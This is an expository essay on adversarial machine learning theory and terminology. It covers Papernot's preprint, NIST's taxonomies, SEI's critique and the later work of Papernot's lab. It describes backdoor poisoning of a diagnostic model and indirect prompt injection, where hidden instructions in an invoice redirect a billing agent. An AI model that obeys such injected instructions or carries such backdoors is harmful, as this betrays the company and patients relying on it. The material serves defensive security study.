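In 2016, Papernot and colleagues tried to prove that an adversary imposes a cost on every learner. Let L be the lowest expected loss that any model in the learner's class can achieve on ordinary data. An attack replaces the ordinary distribution of inputs with another one. They call the attack α-effective if even the model in the class that does best on the attacked distribution has a loss of L + α there. If an adversary with such an attack is present with probability q, then for every model h in the class

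expected loss of h = q × (loss under attack) + (1 − q) × (loss without attack)

≥ q(L + α) + (1 − q)L = L + qα.

With L = 0.05, q = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the result is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, so the possibility of an attack more than doubles the lower bound on the learner's loss. Choosing at random among several models does not help, because the average of their losses cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The true minimum may well be higher than 0.11, because reaching 0.11 would require one model to be the best in its class both with and without the attack.

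The proof is short because Papernot and colleagues define an effective attack as one under which every model in the class does badly, so the only remaining step is to take a weighted average. They also considered a weaker definition, under which an attack is effective if it raises the loss of the model already in use. A defender can reduce the damage from that kind of attack by collecting more data or retraining on the adversarial examples.

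The preprint has a drawing of a plausible case of such an attack. The learner can use only straight lines to separate two classes, and the true boundary curves sharply in one corner with little data. An adversary who takes all inputs from that corner defeats every straight line. Papernot and colleagues left open when such attacks exist in general, and whether an adversary would have the resources to carry them out.

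### Richer models

A curved boundary would fit that corner better. The preprint's second theorem covers this remedy, which is to use a larger class of models. Papernot and colleagues call the larger class β-rich if its best model beats the smaller class's best by a margin β on every distribution. (This β is not the share of poisoned data.) They conclude that if the attack is α-effective against the smaller class, some model in the larger class has an expected loss of at most L + qα − β. With β = 0.04, the 0.11 in the example would fall to 0.07.

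The definition seems to have "min" where it should have "max". As printed, the larger class's best loss must be at most min{l, L − β} for every distribution, where l is the lowest loss any function could achieve. Where the smaller class already reaches l, the larger class would need a loss below l, which is impossible, so no class could qualify. With "max", the larger class must either improve by β or reach l. The theorem also separately assumes that l is well below L − β, which would be pointless if "min" were right. A web copy made from the preprint's source files also has "min", which suggests that the error is the authors' own.

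The proof has a more serious gap. Papernot and colleagues pick the model in the larger class that does best under attack, then treat it as the best on ordinary data too, which the definition doesn't guarantee. With "max", it still follows that the larger class's best model beats the smaller class's best by β on the actual mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, provided the floor for that mixture is low enough. This weaker claim supports the practical advice to use richer models, but not the exact formula.

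Papernot et al. state two limits to this advice. An adversary may find an attack that is effective against the larger class, and then the first theorem applies again. Richer models also need more data. With only 10,000 patient records, a complex model may fit chance patterns in the data and do worse on new patients, so the company would have to find the right complexity by experiment.

### Later theory

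Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, addressed part of the question that the preprint had left open. He showed that when the examples of each class are spread out in certain ways, an adversary can fool any classifier with high probability, using changes only slightly larger than the natural noise in the problem. Bell-shaped distributions, among others, meet this condition. Because the result covers any classifier, using a richer class of models does not prevent such attacks where the condition holds.

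This does not quite show that α-effective attacks exist. Dohmatob's adversary can tailor the changes to the classifier, whereas an α-effective attack in the preprint must produce a single attacked distribution that defeats every model in the class, which is harder. In practice, though, an adversary who can study the deployed model needs to defeat only that one. If they can do so whichever model the defender picks, the same two lines of arithmetic give the same kind of bound.

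In the preprint, Papernot and colleagues called the choice between robustness and accuracy "a false one", because nobody can manipulate a classifier that is right about every possible input. Vassilev and colleagues later reported that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust, and that robust ones may be less accurate. Much of the disagreement comes from using "accuracy" in two senses. The preprint's perfect classifier is right about every input, while a test score measures performance only on typical inputs. Even for test scores the trade-off is not universal, since adversarial training slightly improved the results of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on clean digits.

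Where a trade-off does exist, the NIST report recommends comparing defences on both measures and discarding any that does worse than another on one measure and no better on the other. If several remain, the company can choose between them using the preprint's q, the share of inputs that come from an adversary. Suppose one version of the diagnostic model is wrong about 6 per cent of ordinary scans and 40 per cent of attacked ones, and another is wrong about 9 and 30 per cent. If all errors are equally serious, the first is better as long as q is below about 23 per cent. The company would have to estimate q, which could rise once fraudulent clinics learn which version is in use.

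## What NIST and Papernot's lab took from the paper

The vocabulary in Vassilev and colleagues' 2025 report for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the right starting point for a threat model today. It overlaps with that of Papernot and colleagues' survey, but several words have changed meaning since 2018. The survey's influence on NIST is easier to document in an earlier draft than in the current report.

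### NIST's 2019 draft

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, proposed standard terms for the field. They worked at NIST and at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They reviewed more than a dozen papers and named five as primary sources, including the 2018 survey. Their glossary cites the survey for 40 of its 104 terms, and for 19 of those it is the only reference. The next most cited source, Akhtar and Mian's survey of attacks on computer vision, is cited for 30.

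The 19 terms include "adversarial capabilities", "integrity violation", "oracle attack", "outsiders" and "trust model", whose definition repeats the survey's four classes of actor. They also include "inference", a term in use long before 2018. Tabassi and colleagues warn that their references do not assign credit for coining a term. They cite a survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli for "evasion attack", and two others for "poisoning attack". The count therefore shows how useful the survey was to people compiling definitions, but it is weak evidence of how many terms the survey introduced.

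Tabassi and colleagues replaced the survey's adversarial goals with "consequences" in the NIST draft, because the outcome of an attack depends on the defence as well as the attack and may not be what the adversary intended. For example, a fraudulent clinic that wants one false diagnosis might crash the whole service, which is a failure of availability even though the clinic was attacking integrity. The draft also makes privacy a subclass of confidentiality, whereas the survey lists the two side by side.

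The draft is a poor source for exact definitions. Its glossary describes gradient ascent as a way to find a minimum, although the method climbs towards a maximum. One passage defines membership inference as working out whether a record comes from the same distribution as the training data. That would be true of almost any genuine patient's record, whether or not the company had trained on it. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 and replaced it with the first version of what became the 2025 report.

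### Objections from software engineers

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a US research centre for software and cybersecurity, had asked NIST for larger changes. In *Comments on NIST IR 8269* (the draft's official number), three SEI researchers objected that the draft reflected academic work on algorithms more than the problems of deployed systems.

SEI's researchers imagined the same people-counting model at a locked door and in a pharmacy, and supposed that winter hats make it miss people. At the door, someone in a hat could slip in behind an employee, which is a security violation. Anyone may enter the pharmacy, where the security policy protects only the count and the customers' identities. Missing a customer makes the count less accurate but doesn't violate the policy, even if somebody designed the hat to fool the model. Under the survey's definition, anyone who designed the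 hat for that purpose would have breached the model's integrity in both places. SEI's example suggests adding a step to the survey's method, writing down what the system must protect before deciding what counts as an attack.

The SEI researchers also found a target that the draft had missed, the benchmark data that an owner uses to check a model after deployment. An adversary who corrupts these data can make a sound model look faulty, so the owner wastes money on retraining. The adversary can also make a failing model look sound, an attack that the draft had no name for and that does not obviously fit the survey's division into training and inference.

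SEI also complained that many definitions applied only to classification. Of the half a dozen glossary entries it criticised for this, only the one on the transferability of adversarial examples cites the survey. Lastly, SEI asked for an entry on the adversary's goals in the ordinary sense of what someone hopes to gain, such as income.

### Terms in the 2025 report

Vassilev and colleagues restored the attacker's goals as a heading, but they mean the security property the attacker wants to violate, not the gain SEI had in mind. It is unclear whether SEI's comments influenced the change.

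Vassilev and colleagues' current report cites three papers with Papernot as first author, on transferability, black-box attacks and defensive distillation, but not the 2018 survey. The citations therefore do not show that the report took anything from the survey, though some of the similarities between the two may have come through the 2019 draft.

| What the term describes | 2018 survey | 2019 draft | 2025 report |
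|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a model's parameters | Confidentiality | Confidentiality | Privacy ("model extraction") |
| Learning about people in the training data | Privacy | Privacy, within confidentiality | Privacy ("data privacy attacks") |
| Knowing only part of the model's internals | White-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Tampering with the learning algorithm | Logic corruption | Logic corruption | Source code control |
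| Sending inputs and observing answers | Oracle | Oracle | Query access |
| Getting round safeguards against harmful use | No term | No term | Misuse violation |
| Attacking through a supplier | No separate class | No separate class | Supply chain attack |

The matches for "logic corruption" and "oracle" are inferred from the definitions, and the first is only approximate. An attacker with "source code control" can change the algorithm's code, including any outside software libraries it uses, while an attacker with "model control" can change the parameters directly. Both would count as logic corruption in the 2019 draft. "Query access" is a better term than "oracle" for a threat model because it refers to something the company grants and can limit, for example to 5,000 queries a month.

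The meaning of "privacy" has changed the most. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that "confidentiality" is more usual in traditional cybersecurity, but they follow machine learning researchers, who tend to use "privacy" for leaks about the model as well as its data. The drawback is that one word now covers harm to both the patients and the company that owns the model. Naming the attack is safer, because readers can tell who loses what from "model extraction" or "membership inference", whichever edition of the vocabulary they know.

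The definition of "white-box" has become stricter. In the survey, an adversary who knows the model's architecture or parameters is a white-box attacker. In the 2025 report, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and anyone with partial knowledge is a grey-box attacker. A company that reads "secure against white-box attacks" in an older paper should check what the attackers in the tests knew.

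NIST kept both senses of "targeted". In the 2019 draft, "targeted misclassification" is an attack that aims for a particular wrong answer, and in the 2025 report, "targeted poisoning" is an attack aimed at a few particular inputs.

Some of the new attack classes do not fit the survey's division between training and inference. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker adds a pattern to some training records and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error. A hospital clerk could add a small mark to scans labelled healthy, so that the model learns to classify any marked scan as healthy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also distinguish "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker cannot change the labels. A technician who can edit scans but not diagnoses would be limited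 to clean-label attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues also added "energy-latency attacks", in which an attacker with only query access sends inputs that take the model an unusual amount of time or energy to process. They cite *Sponge Examples*, a 2020 paper that Papernot wrote with Ilia Shumailov and others. These attacks give availability a fairly clear meaning even for a model considered apart from its system, because its owner can measure the time and energy each answer takes.

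Generative AI, which produces text or images, has its own taxonomy in the report. Many of the attacks in it use prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes the model depart from its developer's instructions. The injection is indirect if the attacker hides the text in something the model will read, such as a web page. Prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, so the technique alone does not identify the attacker's goal. The index also lists supply chain attacks alongside these goals, although that category describes where an attack enters rather than what the attacker wants.

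Each attack also has a code, such as NISTAML.031 for model extraction, which helps when two teams use different words for the same attack. NIST announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on the first page of the index, so it is worth checking the corrections before citing a code.

### Papernot's keynote

Papernot himself moved away from the survey's scheme within six months of its publication. In October 2018, when he was at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, he gave a keynote at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. The written version, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), deliberately departs from what he called the "classic" presentation, which is organized by phase of attack and security property. He referred readers who wanted that presentation to existing surveys, probably including his own.

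Instead he went through ten principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in the 1970s for designing secure computer systems. These principles concern what a company should build, whereas the survey's categories help it describe its adversaries. "Fail-safe defaults", for example, means refusing access unless there is a reason to grant it. A company that keeps retraining its model on new records could test each updated version on held-back data, and discard the update by default if performance changed too much. An attacker would then have to poison the model gradually, which takes more effort.

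Another principle, "work factor", compares the resources an attack requires with those the attacker has. Papernot observed that whoever moves second has the advantage. A defender who suspects a backdoor can alter the model after the attacker has committed to a pattern. When a model's owner plants a "watermark", a deliberate backdoor that would identify stolen copies, the thief moves second and can try to remove it. He thought removing such patterns was often easier than inserting them robustly.

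The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2020), a security research group, followed Papernot in working through the principles in a risk analysis, but judged that his work "only begins to scratch the surface" of secure design. BIML thought early work on the subject had concentrated on protecting existing systems.

Papernot drew three research directions from the principles: control over which inputs and answers a system accepts, records that reveal when someone has compromised it, and formal definitions of security. He later moved to the University of Toronto, where he leads the CleverHans Lab, which shares its name with an open-source library of attacks he helped design. The lab's projects fit these directions fairly well and are closer to the keynote than to the 2018 survey. A common author and similar concerns do not show that the projects grew out of the survey.

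### Refusing to answer

To show why a model should sometimes refuse to answer, Papernot described an insurer's model with three categories: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. Given the records of a patient who is merely nearsighted, the model has to pick one of the three. He proposed "admission control", in which the system runs the model in isolation and inspects the input and output before releasing an answer.

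The model's confidence score is a bad test, because an adversary can often raise it by altering the input. Papernot preferred Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a method he had developed with McDaniel. It finds the training examples whose internal representations in the network are most similar to that of the new input. If those examples have different labels, the system treats the answer as uncertain and can withhold it. Such filters are limited because stricter ones also reject more legitimate inputs, and because adversarial examples are known to be hard to detect.

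The lab still works on models that can decline to answer. Papernot's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2025), which he wrote with Stephan Rabanser and others.

### Keeping records

Papernot recommended keeping logs to help catch attacks that such checks miss. For example, if the logs show that a clinic sent many queries in a short time that exactly match training records, it may be attempting membership inference. He admitted that nobody knew how to distinguish queries made to copy a model from ordinary queries.

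Proof-of-learning, a later project of the lab, helps developers show that a stolen model is theirs. The developer keeps a record of the training process, including intermediate versions of the model, and a verifier repeats some of the steps to check that the results match the record. Someone who only copied the model's parameters would not have that record. Because the record is kept outside the model, a thief cannot remove it as they might remove a watermark. The lab's work on dataset inference uses something close to the insurer's attack on the owner's behalf, treating traces of the training data in a suspect model as evidence of theft.

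Machine unlearning aims to remove a record's influence from a trained model. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the company claims to have removed their record's influence. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot verify this claim from the finished model, because training on different datasets can produce the same parameters. The auditor can at most check which unlearning procedure the company ran.

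The University of Toronto's profile page *Nicolas Papernot* also lists cryptographic auditing among the group's recent projects. In such an audit, a company proves something about its model, such as that the model was trained with differential privacy, without revealing the parameters or the patients' records. The auditor is hard to place among the survey's four classes of actor, because an auditor doesn't supply data, build the system or use it, and "outsider" is a poor description of someone the company has agreed to satisfy.

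### Formal guarantees

Papernot used differential privacy as the model for a formal definition because it requires no assumptions about the adversary, and security had no equivalent. He asked whether a security definition should cover the training data as well as the algorithm, whether it should treat attacks at training and inference together, and how it could avoid conditions that make sense only for images, such as a limit on the size of changes to pixels.

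His main example of a practical guarantee was PATE, a method for private learning that he and others had developed before the lab existed. With PATE, the diagnostic company might divide its 10,000 patient records into 100 groups and train a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the diagnosis for each new scan, and the system adds random noise to the vote counts before choosing the diagnosis with the highest count. A "student" model learns from these diagnoses, and the company deploys only the student. Each patient's record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change at most one of the 100 votes on each scan.

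If 95 of 100 teachers agree, changing one vote doesn't change the result. If they split 51 to 49, changing one vote can produce a tie, so the answer reveals more about individual patients. A close vote is also more likely to give a wrong answer. In follow-up work, Papernot and his co-authors released a label only when the teachers strongly agreed, and both privacy and accuracy improved.

The survey's 2016 preprint ended on a tension between privacy and precise predictions. This result shows that a better design can sometimes improve both, though it does not remove the tension. The comparison was with an earlier version of PATE, not with a model trained without privacy protection, and each teacher in the example would have only 100 records to learn from.

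The keynote's example of dividing privileges between parties has aged less well. Papernot chose federated learning, in which each hospital would compute changes to a shared model and send those instead of its records. In *Nicolas Papernot*, the Steacie Prize's 2025 summary of his research, he reported that his group had shown that models can leak training data, particularly when distributed training reveals these intermediate updates. Keeping the records inside the hospital is therefore not enough to protect the patients.

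### AI agents

The lab has since turned to AI agents, which take actions as well as give answers. It has studied the use of agents to make computer worms more adaptable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which Papernot co-wrote with Hanna Foerster and others, deals with "system-level security" for agents that operate a computer. An agent that handled the diagnostic company's billing might read a clinic's invoice and then make a payment, so hidden instructions in the invoice could cost the company money even if every diagnosis was correct. The survey took a similar view of the whole system when it followed data from the sensor through the model to the action taken on its output. But designing security around the whole system is a much older idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of least privilege and complete mediation, which limit what each program may do and check every access, apply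 to agents more directly than anything in the survey's tables of attacks.
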